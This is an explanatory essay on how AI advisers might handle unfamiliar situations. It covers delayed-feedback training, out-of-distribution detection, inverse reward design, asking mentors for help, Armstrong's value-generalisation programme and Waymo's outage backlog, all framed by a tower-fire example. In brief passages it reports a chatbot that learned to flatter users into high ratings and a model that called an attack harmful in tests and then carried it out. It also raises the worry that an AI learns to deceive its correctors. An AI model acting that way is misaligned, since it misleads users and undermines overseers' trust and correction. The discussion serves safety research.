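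The most recent of these methods, *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), gives people something closer to experience by simulating what would happen after they followed an AI's advice, and only then asking for feedback. People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, so a chatbot that recommends products can earn a good rating by making a poor product sound suitable. In a study with human users, a system trained on the delayed feedback helped people achieve their goals better than one trained on immediate feedback, which had learned to please them.

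Commanders could similarly watch a simulated tower fire develop before they rate an order. This would give them some of the feedback that real tower fires are too rare to provide. However, a single run could mislead them. If an order has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a collapse and each commander sees one run, nine out of ten will see the order succeed and one will see a collapse. Each commander should instead see many runs of the same fire, with a collapse in about one run in ten, and then judge whether the order was reasonable given what the adviser knew at the time. The simulation also has to model the steel correctly, or the commanders will learn from unrealistic fires.

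### Choosing what to ask for

What designers should ask people depends on how a situation is unfamiliar. If little of importance has changed, they can just ask what to do. Otherwise, they need to ask about whatever part of a person's knowledge still applies, such as the cues they use, what they think causes events, or their goals and how they prioritize them. Sometimes the most useful thing a person can tell them is where their competence ends.

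| What is new | What to ask for | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Little of importance | A verdict | "Would you send a crew into this house?" |
| The stakes are higher | The priority of each goal | "At what risk of collapse would you keep the crew out if two hundred people were trapped?" |
| Familiar cues occur together for the first time | A causal explanation, then verdicts on several versions of the case | "What does a strong wind change when you open up a house?" |
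| A familiar cue has a different meaning | A causal explanation from someone who understands the change | "How could these panels make a fire in one flat dangerous to the neighbours?" |
| Nobody at the scene knows the decisive cue | The limit of the person's competence, and who knows more | "What would you need to measure, and who could interpret the result?" |
| A new action is possible | The goal behind the old action | "Did you hold back to protect the crew, or because nobody inside could survive?" |
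| The disaster is rare but somebody understands it | Early cues, with the probability from records or engineers | "What was the first sign of trouble at the warehouse?" |
| Goals conflict, or a concept no longer clearly applies | Each goal, its priority and the reason for it, including any disagreement | "Should a crew risk their lives for an uploaded mind, and what would change your answer?" |

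## Recognising an unfamiliar case and handing it over

Designers can't ask people about every case in advance, but they could build a system that recognises when a case goes beyond what people taught it, then stops and hands the decision to a person. The fire adviser would then only have to notice that the tower is unlike the fires it learned from, without working out what people would want there.

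Kahneman and Klein give some reason to think this is possible, at least for human experts. Some physicians can tell, by comparing a patient's symptoms with patterns they know, that no familiar illness fits, and they then search deliberately for the diagnosis. But a sound intuition and a faulty one feel the same, so a fire commander may notice that a door has jammed and still be unable to tell from their own confidence whether they have misjudged the fire.

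### What machine detectors measure

Many detectors for unfamiliar inputs rely on the model's confidence. For example, an image classifier assigns a probability to each of its possible labels, and the detector flags the image if the highest probability is low.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that low confidence and unfamiliarity are different things. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A classifier can also be unsure how to label a familiar kind of photograph because it contains several objects.

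Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the confidence-based detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

A detector like this would not help a fire service much. Suppose that 10 fires in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 40 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It would miss six unfamiliar fires and give about 54 warnings, only four of them correct. Commanders who had already checked dozens of false alarms might ignore a correct warning about the tower.

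Other detectors measure how far the model's internal description of an input lies from its descriptions of the training examples. This is closer to an expert's sense of what is typical, but the descriptions include only the features the model's task required. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, because the classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. Training an adviser on house fires would likewise not have required it to represent heat shielding.

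The obvious remedies have problems too. Designers can add a category for "anything else", but they have to fill it with examples. In one test, a model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Designers can also treat uncertainty about the model itself as a warning, for example by training several models and checking whether they disagree. But training on more data of the familiar kind shrinks this uncertainty, even for inputs that are still unfamiliar.

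Larger models that learned from more varied data did better. But even with the largest model Li and colleagues tested, any detector using its features would still have an error of over 5 per cent on one difficult set of images. *CORE* (2026) describes a newer method that combines the model's confidence with information in its features that doesn't affect its choice of label. This could catch some inputs that a confidence score misses, but only if the model has learned a feature that distinguishes them.

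Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. A current language model can also reason about whether something is odd and look for more information, as the best models do in ARC-AGI-3. The adviser in the tower would need to do this because a solid-looking building and a small fire are both familiar inputs. No detector can find missing heat shielding in data that contain no trace of it, so the adviser would have to request the steel's temperature.

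### Goals that disagree about lava

Much of what is new about a case, such as the unusual colour of a house, doesn't matter. Inverse reward design instead identifies cases in which the designer's instructions leave the goal unclear. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for rewards that designers write down, but the idea also applies to goals that a system infers from demonstrations.

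In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise because Alice never thought about it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes on the maps she had in mind:

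P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ e^(β × true score of the resulting behaviour on the test maps)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Since the test maps contain no lava, the true weight on lava does not affect the right-hand side. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot should consider every possible weight.

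As an invented example, suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot considers three possible weights for lava, all equally likely.

| True weight on lava | Score of the direct route | Score of the detour |
|---|---|---|
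| +10 | 17 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| −10 | −3 | 2 |

The direct route averages 7 points and the detour 2, so a robot that maximised its average score would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The direct route could score −3, while the detour never scores below 2, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when Alice had given them no lava sensor and they had to work from raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. The labels also made it harder for the cautious robots to discover which parts of the reward were uncertain. An adviser would have a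 similar problem if it had already classified the tower as an ordinary building with a small fire.

The same caution applies to the earlier problem of smoke and structural weakness, in which three pairs of weights fitted every house fire. For an attack that would save three people, the score under the least favourable pair was −1 both in the weak building with little smoke and in the sound building with heavy smoke, so a cautious adviser would keep the crew out of both. If the commanders were worried only about weakness, three people in the sound building would die needlessly.

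Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. It might also avoid a harmless new colour of paint, unless its designers had told it that people don't care about paint. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the robot considers.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards only measure how options compare with each other. If the designers give "stay where you are" a score of zero under every possible goal, the robot will tend to stop when it is uncertain. This is sensible for a robot beside lava, but using the same score at the tower would mean assuming that waiting is safe for the two hundred people above the fire.

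### Deciding when to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to eventually need to ask its designer follow-up questions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that asking can work even when some mistakes cannot be undone. The learner starts with no knowledge of its environment, and at each step it can ask a mentor to show it what they would do.

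The learner first works out which action it would take by itself. It then finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action. If even that case is too different from the present one, it asks. Otherwise it usually goes ahead. The proof assumes that advice carries over between similar cases:

change in the chance of avoiding disaster ≤ L × distance between the cases

If L is 0.01 and the earlier case is 3 units away, reusing the mentor's advice changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most 3 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues show that, over a long enough period, the learner does almost as well as the mentor on average and asks the mentor for help at a shrinking proportion of steps.

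That proportion may shrink very slowly. Their limit on the number of questions grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a case. If we ignore the other factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten.

Like the guarantees for imitation, this one measures the learner only against its mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor would mistakenly send a crew into the tower.

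The assumption about similar cases is harder to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the cases would have to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, two towers may look identical even though only one has lost its heat shielding. The proof doesn't require the learner to know the best description, but it does assume that the learner can reliably measure how unfamiliar a case is, which current detectors often can't do.

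### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong wants AI systems to do more than stop. In 2026 he proposed a three-stage research programme on value generalisation, by which he means extending human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met.

1. **Recognise that a case is new in a way that matters to values.** Almost every case is new in some respect, so an AI that stopped at all of them would be useless.
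2. **Choose the concepts that bear on the case.** A selective description can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal. An AI that picks out the central facts can also ask a person a question that makes clear what is at stake.
3. **Reach a verdict and criticise it.** The AI repeats the process, using feedback from people, and keeps checking whether its description still fits.

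Armstrong draws on work by Klein and his colleagues on how people make sense of events. He thinks that people usually notice an unfamiliar case, or a missing fact, without reasoning in words. Transcripts of people thinking through moral problems would therefore help mainly with the third stage. The surgeons left out most of their decisions while teaching, which supports his view, though careful interviews recovered some of those decisions.

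Even the first stage, which seems to be all a system needs if it only has to stop and ask, requires some understanding of values. The computer running an uploaded mind looks like any other computer, so the adviser has to suspect that a mind in software could deserve rescue before it can see that it might matter whether the computer burns. Its question to the commander must also mention the mind, because a commander who hears only that a computer is at risk will sensibly let it burn.

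Armstrong contrasts his approach with two others. In naive generalisation, a system extends its existing categories, like a classifier that was trained on photographs of wolves in snow and calls a husky in snow a wolf. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting the system. He doubts that enough corrections will teach an AI to generalise values by itself, or that it will learn this before it learns to deceive the people correcting it.

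His main reason for building the ability explicitly is that an AI might know what people would want and still pursue something else. Designers could build an explicit method into the AI's goals from the start. The tests in which Claude Mythos 5 called an attack harmful and then carried it out show that this can happen, but not that his method would prevent it.

He also argues that other safety methods depend on value generalisation. Suppose designers tell an AI to act only on the free choices of well-informed people. The AI then has to decide which facts people need and what counts as pressure. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" would usually be coercive, but we would want the AI to say it if it were true.

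To illustrate what current models lack, Armstrong adapted an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong asked one of Anthropic's Claude models about a man who grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says the fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude argued that the fellow was human. It mentioned Diogenes and suggested that the man should have used a plucked bird, without considering that he might already be holding one.

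This is one answer to one question, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. Many people would also assume that a "fellow" was human. The anecdote illustrates how a model can reason well from a description without questioning it, but it doesn't show that people would do better.

Armstrong accepts that his programme would make AI more capable as well as safer. To learn how smiling relates to happiness, an AI has to learn a lot about how the world works, and the same method would help it pursue other goals. He still prefers to develop the ability early, while models are weaker and easier to control. He favours doing this in a company, partly because a company can keep dangerous results private, and he wants an independent ethics board to own the inventions. But he concedes that the board would have little power if the staff could leave and continue the work elsewhere.

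### Objections to the programme

One critic replied that the chicken test gives the model too little information. People watching Diogenes would see the bird, but the model received only a few misleading words. A system that could describe the scene accurately might solve the problem. Armstrong answered that such systems also fail in unfamiliar scenes, and that self-driving cars still need human oversight for this reason.

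The broader objection is that larger models and better training may supply the missing ability. Armstrong replies that developers can usually train a model to pass any particular test without making it generalise. The results on ARC-AGI-3 make his reply less convincing, but those games don't test values. One commenter who thought people underestimate language models still agreed that an AI can become more capable in new situations without extending human values to them. Armstrong adds that if models learn to generalise by themselves, his work becomes more urgent.

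The critic of the chicken test thought that later training was mainly at fault. On this view, a language model learns human concepts fairly well from text, but training that rewards success at tasks then teaches it to pursue success in the narrowest sense. If so, developers' priority should be to change what they reward. Better generalisation would help only if the AI also acted on the values it had worked out.

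The same critic asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong hopes to show, through tests and partly through proof, that an AI generalises values at least as well as any human would. That might be possible where thoughtful people agree, but a test seems hard to design for the uploaded mind, since people have no agreed answer to compare with the AI's.

### Too many questions at once

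Waymo's driverless taxis can ask a remote worker for help. When a traffic light has lost power, they treat it as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a worker to confirm that this is the safest choice.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars stopping in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

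Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff struggled to reach the company by phone, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

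Asking a person for help when uncertain is a sensible precaution, but it can fail if many cars ask at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, each of whom can answer one question a minute. If 1 per cent of the cars ask for help in a typical minute, the workers get 10 questions and can easily keep up. If a power cut makes 600 cars ask at once, the last car waits half an hour. A company that planned for the average number of questions would not be ready, because a single event can make many cars uncertain at the same time.

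Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

After the power cut, Waymo arranged to send instructions to the whole fleet so that cars at dark traffic lights wouldn't need to ask for help. This was possible because people already knew the right rule. New kinds of problems have kept appearing. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a state order that followed incidents in construction zones. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars caused traffic jams that same week because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

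### Whether the person can help

The remote workers knew what to do at a dark traffic light, but a commander who takes over from the adviser at the tower may never have seen a similar fire. The commander may also have been paying less attention. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Like the pilots who met an unexpected stall, the commander would have to work out what was happening before using what they knew.

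The adviser can make this easier by giving the evidence along with the question. The commander would learn what to check and whom to call from a message like "Two doors have jammed above the fire, and I don't know whether the steel has lost its shielding", but would learn almost nothing from "Unfamiliar situation, please confirm".

Whether to ask also depends on how long the answer takes. Waiting is worthwhile if

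(adviser's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

Suppose the adviser would give the wrong order 20 per cent of the time, a wrong order causes 100 deaths on average, and each minute of delay causes two. Asking a commander who would be wrong 15 per cent of the time would save five lives on average, so the adviser should wait no more than two and a half minutes for the answer. It could wait up to seven and a half minutes for a structural engineer who would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. In practice nobody would know these numbers precisely, but designers can at least make the engineer easy to reach.

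While it waits, the adviser could ask for temperature readings and have crews clear the stairs. Both would be useful whether or not the steel is bare.

People may want a human to make some decisions even if the human is no more accurate than an AI. Residents and firefighters might reasonably object to a machine deciding how many lives to risk, and a commander can answer to them afterwards in a way that an AI can't. This is a good reason to hand over a moral question, such as whether to risk the crew for the uploaded mind, but it doesn't make the commander's decision better informed.

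If nobody replies in time, the adviser needs a rule. Waiting outside protects the crew but puts the residents at greater risk, and going in does the opposite. The fire service should choose the rule before the fire, with the help of engineers, firefighters and people who live in towers.
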